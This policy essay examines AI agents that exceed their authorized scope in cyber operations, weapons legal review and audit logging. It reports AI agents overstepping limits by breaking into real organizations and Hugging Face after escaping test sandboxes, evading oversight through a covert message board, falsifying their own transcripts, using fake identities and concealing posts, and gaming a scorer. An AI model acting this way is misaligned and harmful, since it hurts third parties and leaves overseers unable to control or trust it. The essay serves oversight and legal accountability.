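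No government in these cases has publicly disciplined its own officials because a tool exceeded its authorization. Outsiders cannot tell whether any tool did so, because they have seen the code but not the orders. For example, Stuxnet's infections of 40,000 computers outside Iran were within scope if its order permitted infections anywhere in the world, but almost all its infections were breaches if the order named only Natanz.

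### Reading a limit before release

Symantec's analysts worked out Stuxnet's limits without help from its developers. A reviewer inside the agency, with the source code and access to the programmers, would have had a much easier job. Each limit is also simple to test. The reviewer can connect 32 frequency converters to a controller, confirm that the worm does not attack it, then add one more to see whether it does. She can set a computer's clock to June 25, 2012, and check that the worm does not install. She can put an infected drive into four computers in turn and see whether the fourth stays clean.

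When an AI agent is given a goal but no fixed steps, reviewers have fewer lines of code to read that set limits on what it does. They can still test the limits in a gateway around the agent, as they would test Stuxnet's.

Stuxnet would have spread beyond Iran even if it had passed such tests. Its limit of three computers per drive worked as written, and the worm still reached more than 155 countries. Its designers may have misjudged how many drives and laptops moved between companies. Because the rule was written down, a lawyer with no knowledge of centrifuges could still have asked before release how many drives there would be.

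## AI agents that went beyond their assigned scope

Stuxnet's code checked for its target, which spared even computers that its developers had never thought about. An AI agent's operators usually define its scope in a written instruction instead, which the agent has to interpret at every step. The agent can therefore exceed its scope even when all its software works as its programmers intended.

Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, compare agents with the older tools of penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's consent to find weaknesses. Even an ordinary network scanner can wreck delicate equipment in a power plant, but the rules of the test limit where testers run it. Happe and colleagues argue that agents loosen three limits at once, on a tool's actions, its effects and the skill needed to use it, so a tight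 limit on one can no longer make up for a loose limit on another.

A target check written in code blocks any system its author forgot to list, but an agent may treat an omission from its instructions as permission. For example, an agent told to copy four mailboxes from a mail server might also use the hosting provider's console because the instruction didn't rule it out.

### Misreading, persistence and misconfiguration

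An agent can misread its instructions and treat something outside its scope as inside it, for example by opening the mailbox of a different employee with the same name. An agent can also have a clear limit, or strong evidence of one, and go past it because it blocks the agent's goal. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior". In other cases, operators misconfigure the environment, so a barrier they rely on does not exist.

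These failures need different remedies. Clearer wording can prevent a misreading, but it does much less to stop an agent from going past a limit it has already identified. Stopping that takes better training or a barrier outside the model. To catch a misconfiguration, engineers have to test the barrier before the agent starts. Most of the 2026 cases involved more than one of these failures, and Anthropic changed its view of which mattered most in its own.

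### Claude's attacks on real organizations

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three organizations during tests. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must find hidden data by breaking into a machine on a fictional network. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, and they set no limits on where it could look. But Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had misunderstood each other, and the machines had a live internet connection.

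Anthropic found the first three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The total may include runs in which Claude never connected, so it is a poor guide to how often a model attacks outsiders once it is connected. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. The four incidents occurred across seven runs, four of them by Opus 4.7 against the same company.

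| Model | What it reached | What it did about signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Systems of outside organizations | Tried to abandon the task, had no way to do so, and then broke in |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A company with the same name as the fictional target, including several hundred rows of live data; it also deleted records | Recognized in all four runs that the company was real, and continued |
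| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that installed a malicious package it had published, and then a security company's database | Wrote that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | One company's web application, after scanning about 9,000 possible targets | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

In July, Anthropic blamed the misconfiguration more than the models. It argued that the models had been told they were offline and had mistaken real systems for parts of the exercise, which was arguably reasonable. By late October, Anthropic (2026) had withdrawn much of that explanation. It now thinks the models tended to dismiss evidence that the internet was real and were willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. It also regrets using what Claude wrote to make strong claims about what Claude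 believed.

The revision rests partly on experiments in which researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in the transcript, changed the evidence and checked whether it acted differently. Mythos 5 kept attacking when they made it clearer that the environment was real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by chance, since it continued attacking in most of the repeats. Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized it.

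The misconfiguration made the models' actions possible but does not fully explain them. Anthropic thought in July that a prompt listing the systems in and out of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. The result for Opus 4.7 supports this, but Mythos 5's behavior is harder to explain because it had already written down the reason not to act.

An OpenAI model made nearly the same mistake as Opus 4.7 in another of Irregular's misconfigured tests. OpenAI (2026) reports that the fictional target's name matched a real domain, and that the model exploited a weakness in that domain's website and used credentials it found to operate the site. Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's own data, though its audit was still under way in August.

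### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. It had cut the agents off from the internet except for an internal service that supplied software packages. From July 8, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service to reach the internet. They worked out that Hugging Face might hold material related to the test, and broke into its production systems between July 11 and July 13.

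OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets and took full control of at least one underlying machine. They also obtained credentials and limited internal data, downloaded four private code repositories, and used accounts belonging to users of other companies' services. No person approved any of this, including the move into third parties' systems, the decision an agency would most need to reserve for an officer.

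An outside team from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in supposedly separate environments had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. At least one agent judged another's activity malicious and took no part.

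The accounts differ slightly on what the agents were after. OpenAI says they were searching for the test's answers, while Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring software worked. In a summary of the latter report, Greenblatt (2026) writes that within four hours the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. In both accounts, Hugging Face was only a means to a score. One of its employees, Adrien Carreira, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A government whose ministry had suffered the same intrusion would take little comfort from this, since it would see only the stolen credentials.

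The test's design made agents more likely to look for a way out. In OpenAI's own testing, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from that group. The model that did most of the damage had also been trained to be persistent, and OpenAI later found cases in which that training had rewarded agents for exploiting weaknesses in their environment to finish a task. Agents that were allowed more reasoning were more likely to join the board.

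This intrusion is a hard case for the proposal to enforce an agent's limits with a gateway outside the model. OpenAI had such a barrier, but it had an opening because the agents needed software packages, and their task was to find flaws. Human monitoring wasn't enough either. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by agents in an earlier run of the same test, and the on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion on July 20, a week after it ended. A gateway is still better than an instruction alone, since an agent can't persuade most software to make an exception, but reviewers would have to test it against an agent at least as skilled as the one it confines.

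In 2026, another OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. If an American agency's agent had opened even one such file, the agency would have intruded on the government of a close ally without anyone deciding to.

### Unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests

In July, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, after switching off the developers' filters against hacking. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

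According to OpenAI, the prompt in this exercise identified the simulated networks that the agents could attack and named several systems as out of bounds. AISI meant everything outside the simulated networks to be off limits to attack, but it did not tell the agents which uses of the internet were allowed. It had previously judged such instructions unnecessary for models whose training already discourages harmful acts.

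In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It created several fake identities to press a maintainer into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent malicious files to real people and, after someone challenged its earlier posts, edited them to look harmless. This went further than Anthropic's own four incidents, in which the company reports no concealment. Another agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused its accounts. AISI found no resulting harm, but it notes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

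Part of the cause was a faulty prompt that, in some runs, led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the scope. But in other runs the agent had the instructions it needed and still went outside the scope, so the prompt cannot be the whole explanation. An agent that registers an account with an outside service may have misread a prompt that doesn't mention such accounts. A campaign of fake identities is much harder to explain that way, although AISI could not be certain when the agent recognized that it was acting in the real world. In the title of its follow-up inquiry, published on October 23, AISI called the behavior "alignment failures", meaning departures from what the developers intended.

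### Why the rates disagree

Since July, developers and AISI have run controlled tests of how often models go beyond their assigned scope. In September, AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's cyber filters off, in a full simulation with no real victims. The model carried out unrequested supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that the target depends on and so can reach everyone else who uses it. AISI found that it did this more often than earlier OpenAI models, and The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rates. Socket, which sells protection against such attacks, compares those rates with OpenAI figures that point the other way in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

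| Test | What counted | Results |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's live exercise, July | A run with at least one unsanctioned action on the internet | Mythos 5: 9 of 43 runs (21 percent); GPT-5.6 Sol: 1 of 35 (3 percent) |
| AISI's simulation, September | A supply-chain attack on out-of-scope targets | GPT-6 Astra: 29.2 percent; GPT-5.6 Sol: 6.3 percent |
| OpenAI's own test | Going beyond the authorized target | GPT-5.6 Sol: 48 percent; GPT-6 Astra: 0 percent |
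| Anthropic's replication, October | A severely harmful action in a rebuilt version of the Mythos 5 incident | Mythos 5: about 80 percent; Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1: about 30 percent |

GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its scope in 3 percent of runs in one test and 48 percent in another. It looks much better than Astra in one comparison and much worse in the other because the tests measure different things. In AISI's simulation, a supply-chain attack counts against a model only if the model is able to complete it, so Astra's higher figure probably reflects greater skill as well as greater willingness to exceed its scope. The July counts are also less reliable than they look, because some of Mythos 5's nine runs used accounts that earlier runs had left behind.

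The models may also recognize that they are in a test, and a model that behaves well for that reason may behave worse elsewhere. OpenAI describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorized scope. Across more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol did. OpenAI acknowledges that test recognition limits what its results show about Astra. Recognizing a test can also lead a model to behave worse than it would elsewhere. In Anthropic's replication, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

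A commander therefore cannot use any single percentage to predict how often an agent would leave its scope on a real operation. The behavior has appeared in agents from more than one developer and in more than one test, and it persists in models released since July at rates far too high for an agency that must account for every network it enters.

### How far the evidence applies to state hacking

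None of these agents was working for a state. In the tests, they worked on invented scenarios, some of which had no solution, for developers who wanted to see the limits of what a model could do. A military order would name a real target, and lawyers would probably have read it. The operators would also have more reason to watch the agent closely than researchers who believed that nothing in the exercise was real.

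The removal of safeguards is a weaker reason to discount the tests. Developers' cyber filters block hacking, so an agency that wants an agent to hack must switch them off or obtain a model without them. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* cites reports from June that Anthropic was helping the National Security Agency use a Mythos model for offensive operations. If the reports are right, the filters Anthropic relies on to protect the public presumably do not block the agency's operations.

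An agency could keep other protections, such as standing instructions to stay within bounds and a second model that reviews risky steps. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its public products cut agents' tendency to attack outside infrastructure by more than a hundredfold. A hundredfold cut would still leave about seven of the 700 agents that joined the Hugging Face attack, and one would be enough to put an agency inside a network that nobody had approved it to enter. The reviewing model could also fail. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the agent's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated.

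The most awkward difference is in the evidence that made models stop. The research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, and Mythos 5 did so in the experiments when the proof was unambiguous. Every target in a state operation is real, so that discovery would give an agent no reason to stop. The agent would have to tell an authorized real system from an unauthorized one, which Opus 4.7 failed to do when it found a company with the right name. The Opus 4.7 case is the closest to the mail-server order. It is also somewhat encouraging, because clues about authorization changed what the model did.

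More generally, these tests matter because an agent told to attack has less to hold it back. Developers train models to avoid causing harm, and a model asked to tidy a spreadsheet has no reason to break into anything. When the task is itself a break-in, the training has to permit intrusion in general while still forbidding intrusion into the wrong place. Anthropic has reassured the public that it considers this behavior unlikely in ordinary use, "where Claude is not being instructed to conduct a cyberattack", but an agent used for state hacking would be given that instruction.

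An agent can go beyond its assigned scope without being ordered to attack. In May, an OpenAI agent in a training run had a spreadsheet task that relied on files it could not reach, and it tried to compromise the internal package service to get them. In both that case and the Hugging Face intrusion, the agent had a goal it could not reach by permitted means. The risk is probably higher when an agent is ordered to attack, or when the target closes the approved way in, as the trading company did when it installed its update on the third day.

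The consequences would also be worse in a government operation. Just Security warns that a stray agent could damage bystanders, interfere with other American operations or draw a military response. GitHub, which hosts the project that Mythos 5 targeted, helped AISI remove what the agent had left there. A rival state that found an American agent in its power company's network would be less likely to accept that the agent had strayed while trying to finish a task.

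Rules that require an agent to stop and ask would deal with some of this, if the agent waits for the answer. Socket points to outside tests, described in OpenAI's system card (its published safety report on the model), in which Astra sometimes asked for permission and went ahead without human approval. An agency could test for this before an operation with an exercise based on its own orders. The agency would give the agent the minister's list of four mailboxes, close the approved flaw partway through, and put a simulated hospital on the same machine. It would then count how often the agent asked to use the console and how often the agent used it before anyone replied.

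## Legal review of tools that change after approval

An exercise like that one, with a closed flaw and a simulated hospital, shows how one version of the agent behaved on one network. The agency would also want a lawyer to decide whether it may use the agent at all. Armed forces do this through legal review, in which a lawyer examines a weapon or cyber capability before use and decides whether forces can use it lawfully. The procedure suits shells and missiles because they change little between review and use, whereas an AI agent can change within weeks.

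### Where the duty comes from

The main treaty rule is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. A state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, but few seem to comply. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons.

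The United States and Israel are not parties to Additional Protocol I, but both review their weapons anyway. The American government does so as a matter of policy and denies that the protocol's Article 36 reflects customary law, the unwritten law that binds states whatever treaties they have joined. Buchan argues that every state has a narrower duty to review weapons, because the Geneva Conventions require states to "ensure respect" for the law of war. On his view, a state outside the protocol must still check a weapon before fielding it, but need not do so at the design stage or consider other branches of international law.

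The usual reference for hacking is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a non-binding 2017 study by legal experts of how existing international law applies to cyber operations. Its Rule 110 requires states to ensure that their cyber means of warfare comply with the law of war, and repeats the Article 36 duty for parties to the protocol. *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare*, from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research center in Estonia, treats as unsettled whether other states need a formal review. Most of the manual's experts thought that advice from a commander's legal adviser could be enough.

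American policy requires a legal review of all new or modified weapons. According to the Lieber Institute's *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025), the Pentagon's Law of War Manual extends this requirement to cyber weapons but does not treat every cyber capability as a weapon. The U.S. Army's *Legal Review of Weapons and Weapon Systems* (2019) likewise covers a cyber capability only if it is a cyber weapon.

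The U.S. Air Force's *The Law of War* (2018) goes further by explicitly requiring a review of certain "cyber capabilities," which it categorizes separately from weapons. But this requirement is narrower than the review of "all offensive cyber actions" that Air & Space Forces Magazine described.

### What the reviewer asks

Under the Air Force instruction, the office that wants a tool must describe it, including how it is guided to its target, and state its intended use and reasonably expected effects, with any test results. The reviewer looks for a specific rule in a treaty, customary law or American law that bans or restricts the tool. If there is none, the reviewer considers whether the tool is calculated to cause unnecessary suffering and whether operators can direct it at a specific military objective. A tool fails the review if nobody can aim it and it would by its nature harm military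 and civilian systems alike.

No treaty or customary rule prohibits cyber weapons as such, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025). Existing rules can still apply to particular designs. For example, a program that does harm when its victim performs an innocent act might count as a booby trap. A tool that attacks every visitor to a website, whether soldier or civilian, is indiscriminate.

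For most hacking tools, the review depends on whether operators can aim them and limit their effects. Stuxnet would probably pass because its code checked for one plant before doing damage. NotPetya would probably fail because it wiped whatever it reached and could not distinguish a military computer from a shipping company's.

The test is easy to pass because it concerns the nature of the tool, and a tool with any lawful use is not unlawful by nature. The Tallinn experts expected cyber tools to fail only rarely. An agent that can break into a hospital as easily as a barracks passes, because breaking into the barracks can be lawful. The Air Force doesn't require the reviewer to consider how a unit will use the tool, and the unit must make sure that its own actions are lawful.

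This division of labor works when the unit chooses the target and the route, but an agent makes some of those choices itself. The reviewer of the mail-server agent could skip the hosting provider's console because it seemed like the unit's responsibility, and the unit's lawyer could skip it because no plan mentioned it. Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano argue in the Lieber Institute's piece on war algorithms that when a system makes targeting assessments by itself, the review should also apply the targeting rules, including the duties to distinguish civilian from military objects and to take precautions. That seems right, because otherwise no lawyer may ever examine those choices.

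### Tools that escape review

Many hacking tools are never reviewed because the state does not class them as weapons. A weapon is usually something that can be used to carry out an attack, which the law of war defines as an act of violence against the adversary. Wrecking a turbine qualifies, but states disagree about whether disabling a server without physical damage does. Buchan cites Austria, France, Germany, Japan and New Zealand among the states that count at least some harm of this kind as an attack. The American manual counts a cyber operation as an attack only if the same effects, caused by physical means, would amount to a use of force.

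Article 36 also covers "means" of warfare, which include equipment that directly affects a force's offensive capability. Some scholars therefore hold that a surveillance system needs review if its information feeds into targeting. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems. An agent that mapped an enemy's air-defense network for a later strike would need review under the scholars' reading of Article 36, but might not need it in the United States.

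The Air Force avoids much of this argument by listing effects. Its instruction covers any program intended to deny, disrupt, degrade, destroy or manipulate an adversary's information, systems or networks. It excludes programs used inside the Pentagon's own networks, which would leave out a defensive system like Project Griffin, and programs intended solely to provide access to a target's systems, which would leave out most spying tools.

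The exclusion for access tools depends on what the Air Force intends. This makes sense for a script, because a script with no command to delete files will not delete them except by accident. But an agent sent to copy four mailboxes may also be able to wipe the server, and the exclusion would not require a reviewer to ask what prevents it from doing so.

Another reason peacetime spying falls outside weapons review is that, as Vestner and Borgesano note, such reviews do not include cyber tools intended for use below the threshold of armed conflict, where most state hacking takes place. The minister's lawyer would check that the intelligence statute allows the operation against the trading company, but no weapons rule would require anyone to examine the agent.

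Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja, in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), recommend a less legalistic approach, which they credit to the lawyer Damian Copeland. Reviewers would list a tool's functions, ask whether international law regulates any of them, and check that the tool can comply. An agent that can restart other people's machines would then be reviewed without a dispute over whether it is a weapon.

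### What a reviewer approves in an agent

A lawyer's approval of an agent rests on the AI model, its tools, its instructions and the environment in which it will work. Any of these can change, and the incidents and tests of 2026 showed that each can affect whether an agent stays within its scope. The rates at which agents exceeded their scope differed between models, and Claude Opus 4.7 held back when given extra clues about authorization. Irregular's unintended internet connection and OpenAI's package service gave agents a way out of their environments.

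The state often does not control how a tool changes after approval. Goussac and Liivoja observe that buying military AI is more like buying a service than buying goods, because developers keep updating it. The developer may also hold most of the performance data that a reviewer needs, and contracts or trade secrets can keep that data from the state.

Testing cannot fully make up for a lack of explainability. Buchan warns that a weapon may have an excellent record of telling soldiers from civilians without anyone being able to explain why, so its compliance may be "more luck than judgement". If the technical experts cannot satisfy a reviewer that a system is explainable, predictable and secure, he thinks the reviewer may have to impose strict conditions, such as stable environments or direct human control at all times. A reviewer who doubts that these conditions would work can refuse approval.

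Agents that write exploits during an operation also complicate legal review. The Air Force defines a cyber capability to include any script intended to disrupt an adversary's systems, so a script that an agent writes to crash a server is itself a cyber capability. Read literally, the instruction would require a lawyer to review that script before use. A script meant only to get the agent into the server needs no review, although it could also crash the server if untested. The instruction was written for tools that people develop and buy, and it does not address tools that develop other tools.

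### Four ways to review a changing tool

A lawyer could review the limits on what an agent may do instead of predicting what it will do. The lawyer would approve a list of networks, methods and effects, together with the gateway or other barrier that enforces it. The agent could then write any exploit within those limits. This fits the idea that an approval can cover a class of acts, and many changes to the model would not require a new review. But this depends on the barrier holding, and engineers will have tested it against the old model. A more skilled replacement may find an opening that the old one missed, as OpenAI's agents did. A list of networks would also not have protected a hospital that shared a machine on the list.

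A state can also require a new review whenever defined changes occur. Buchan favors a test of "material change". Software that moves from defending a state's own networks to pursuing attackers on their networks would need a new review, but a drone that was made lighter would not. For physical weapons, Directive 3000.09 already treats substantial changes to algorithms as a possible reason for new senior approval. The weakness of this approach is that someone must first recognize that a change is material. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, Colonel Andrew McKee and Lieutenant Colonel Christina Colclough describe a scenario in which an enemy puts tires on its tanks so that autonomous weapons fail to recognize them, and engineers update the software within hours. They leave open when such retraining requires a new review.

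Frequent testing could reveal changes that nobody announced. The number of tests depends on how rare a failure the reviewer wants to rule out. If an agent leaves its scope in a share *p* of runs, the chance that *n* independent runs all stay within scope is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95 percent confident that *p* is below 1 percent, the reviewer needs 299 runs without a failure. At $168 per run, the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, testing each version of the agent would cost about $50,000. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a thousand with the same confidence would take 2,995 runs without a failure and cost about $500,000.

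Either figure is feasible for a military, but the results may not apply outside the test. The calculation assumes that the real operation resembles the exercise, and Vestner and Borgesano note that realistic simulations remain hard to build. The agent may also recognize the exercise and behave differently. Even a 1 percent rate is high for an agency that runs many operations. Over 100 operations, it gives a 63 percent chance that an agent strays at least once.

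The remaining option is to review each operation. Germany reviews cyber tools alongside operational planning, so a lawyer considers the tool and the target together. This helps with an agent because the lawyer can ask what else runs on the company's server. But Buchan doubts that commanders and their legal advisers in the field will always have the technical knowledge to judge an AI system, or the chance to consult people who do. An adviser who sees the tool only days before launch can do little about its design. The review also ends at launch, so it does not cover anything the agent invents afterwards.

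McKee and Colclough suggest that Army headquarters review the base system once and that legal staff in the theater of operations review modifications. This would suit agents fairly well if the headquarters review set the limits and specified the tests, and the local lawyer saw new test results from the version that will run. Without those results, the lawyer would be approving a model based on its predecessor's record.

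### An update before launch

Suppose the agency with the mail-server order reviews its agent, although no weapons rule requires this. On March 1, a lawyer approves the agent after 300 practice runs in which it always asked before touching a system outside the order. On March 12, the developer replaces the underlying model. The agency plans to launch on March 20, with the same instructions and the same four mailboxes. Whether the approval still holds depends on which rule the agency has adopted.

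| Rule | What requires a new review | Effect of the March 12 update |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force instruction | Anything beyond a "minor modification", which is a change needed to deploy, use, control or recover the tool that leaves its intended effects the same | The approval holds if the agency needed the update to run the agent; it is arguable if the update was optional |
| Army policy, as McKee and Colclough describe it | Soldiers' modifications that substantially change the intended use or anticipated effects | The approval holds unless somebody expects different effects |
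| *Tallinn Manual 2.0* | "Significant changes", as opposed to minor ones that do not affect operational effects | Unclear without tests |
| British policy (2016) | Any change in a system's use or capability | New review if the new model can do more |
| Australian guide (2024), for autonomous weapons | Review continues while the system is in service | The review covers the new model as a matter of course |

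The Air Force introduced its exemption for minor modifications in 2018. The exemption is sensible for a script, because an update that keeps the intended effects will usually keep the actual effects too. The mail-server agent's intended effect, copying four mailboxes, is the same before and after March 12. But the agent may now do unintended things more or less often, and the exemption does not refer to how often they happen.

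Suppose the agency repeats its 300 runs and the new model opens the provider's console without asking in six of them. The lawyer's conclusions about the statute and the tool's purpose are still sound, but the finding that the agent asks first is now false. A lawyer who had known about this behavior on March 1 would probably have refused approval or insisted on a gateway. The parts of the review that relied on tests of the old model should therefore lapse. It would be safer to treat them as lapsed before the new results arrive, since the agency cannot know in advance whether an update has made the agent better or worse.

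The agency can avoid much of the problem by naming the model version in the approval and keeping that version until the operation ends. This requires either a copy on its own machines or a contract that stops the developer from replacing it. But the agency then misses later corrections to the model. Anthropic's newer models did severe harm less often than Mythos 5 in the rebuilt incident, so an agency that had frozen Mythos 5 would have missed that improvement.

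Freezing the model also does not stop the environment from changing. When the trading company installs its update on the third day, it closes the approved way in. No review before launch will have covered the route the agent takes next, so only the duty to stop and ask addresses this problem.

### What states have disclosed

In October 2026, Malik, Nayak and colleagues wrote in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* that no state had publicly disclosed an Article 36 review of an AI-driven cyber tool, but they cited no source. Nayak and colleagues make the same claim about AI cyber weapons in another paper, but the two papers share most of their authors, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

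The claim is probably true. No published counterexample is known, and it fits what independent scholars report about the secrecy of legal reviews. But states seldom publish reviews of any weapon, so the lack of published reviews is poor evidence that they have not reviewed AI cyber tools. American reviews would not be Article 36 reviews in the strict sense, because the United States is not a party to the protocol. The US Air Force keeps permanent files of its reviews, and some of those could concern AI tools without the public knowing.

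Nayak and colleagues propose that states review every autonomous cyber weapon, with at least one independent expert on AI governance on the panel. States would deposit the findings with the International Committee of the Red Cross within 90 days of the weapon being ready for use. Few states would hand over findings on a secret tool, and a developer might replace the model before the 90 days were up. Publishing the method of review is more realistic. Australia published a guide to its reviews in 2024, and Goussac and Liivoja think openness about method can build confidence even when results stay secret. Outsiders could learn from such a guide whether a state repeats its tests after a model update.

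Goussac and Liivoja (2026), in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, call rigorous legal reviews essential but insufficient. In their earlier piece, they explain that a system found unlawful should be stopped, but if it is found lawful, officials still have to weigh technical, strategic and ethical advice.

### Pressure to review faster

On September 28, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth signed a memo to field defenses against drones faster. According to ExecutiveGov, lawyers should finish reviewing these weapons within ten days of getting the information they need. Equipment that is not a weapon, such as a passive sensor, will not need a lengthy review. The services may repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use only if a material change has created new risk. The memo shows how the Pentagon treats review when it considers a threat urgent, though it does not cover hacking tools.

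Ten days may be enough for the legal questions, especially since the period starts only when the lawyer has the information. Producing that information for an agent can take longer. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours per run, 299 practice runs would take 192 days one after another, or just under ten days if the agency ran 20 copies at once. A deadline for lawyers would therefore do little harm if the agency had to submit fresh test results before the period began.

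A rule like the one against repeated safety reviews would be more dangerous if the Pentagon applied it to the legal review of agents. Anyone who suspected that an update had created new risk would need tests to prove it. The counter-drone memo also requires officials to use another service's documentation if that service has already cleared a system or component. For an agent, that documentation could describe a model that the developer has since replaced.

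## Logs and the reconstruction of what an agent did

Paperwork that names the wrong model also misleads anyone who later has to explain what an agent did. An inquiry depends on the audit log, a protected record of what a system did, when, on whose authority and with what result. If a human operator does something unauthorized, investigators can fill gaps in the log by questioning the operator. They can also question an AI agent, but after its session ends, a new copy of the same model has only the information about the operation that investigators give it.

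### Four records

An agent's log needs to bring together four records, which different people may keep in different places.

| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open | In the mail-server case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization, with any later approvals | Who permitted what | Whether anyone kept to it | The minister's order for four mailboxes |
| Commands and network traffic | What happened, and when | Why | The login to the provider's console and the restart |
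| The agent's messages and stated reasoning | What the agent had in front of it, and the reasons it gave | Whether those reasons drove the act | The officer's instructions, and a note that the console offers another way in |
| Model version and settings | Which system acted, and whether a lawyer had approved it | What that system did | The name of the model that ran on the day |

The first two records are enough to show the breach, because the order covers one mail server and the traffic includes a login to the console. They do not show whose mistake it was, but the third record helps because it contains the instructions the agent received. If the officer forgot to rule out the provider's systems, much of the fault is the officer's. If the instructions did rule them out, clearer wording would not have helped, and the inquiry should turn to the model and the barriers around it.

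The fourth record has to include the model's settings as well as its name. OpenAI measured a hundredfold difference between its test and product settings, which suggests that the same model can behave very differently depending on its settings.

### What the investigators had to work with

The inquiry into the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a hacking test, is probably the fullest public reconstruction of what AI agents did. On August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

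The outside team, Wijk and colleagues, worked mainly from the agents' message board and transcripts. The agents wrote to each other by creating folders on OpenAI's package server and putting the messages in the folder names. OpenAI copied the server's storage on July 20. Of about 20 million files and folders, 1.2 million had the prefix that agents used for messages. Most of these were fragments of larger files, and reassembling them produced over 70,000 messages and files. Each of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained one agent's actions and raw reasoning.

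One person would need about 1,170 hours, or 29 working weeks, to read the messages and files at one minute each. The transcripts would take far longer, since many ran to millions of tokens. If they averaged 2 million tokens and a person read 300 tokens a minute, reading them all would take about 144,000 hours, or more than 70 working years. Nearly all of this material dates from one week, July 7 to 13.

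Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI, so they had AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. This used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and the team could check only part of them. One agent missed a large amount of data while drafting a chart. Another reported that an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models behind the intrusion, accounting for about 5 percent of the agents. The team did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. An agency that used AI to read its own logs could reduce this risk by choosing a different model from the one under investigation.

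### Testing whether the record was complete

OpenAI chose the first transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. The outside team had about 285 of them and checked how complete the set was by drawing 100 messages at random from the board. Fifteen were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the team could find the agent that wrote the message for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the set held about 30 percent of the relevant activity.

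OpenAI then ran a simple search for any agent that had touched the board and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the team already had. In a new sample of 100 messages, the team traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and nearly all the rest to a likely author. The fuller set changed the findings, and the team learned only then that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. OpenAI was cooperating throughout, so the early shortfall shows that a selected record can mislead even when nobody intends it to. An inspector could run the same test on a state operation by picking random events from the network traffic and looking for them in the agent's transcript.

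The transcripts did not record when individual actions happened, so Wijk and colleagues estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. When an agent's working environment reset, its recent transcript and its own memory of that period disappeared. The team estimates that 3 to 4 percent of the activity record was lost this way, and one agent remarked that it had found messages it did not remember sending.

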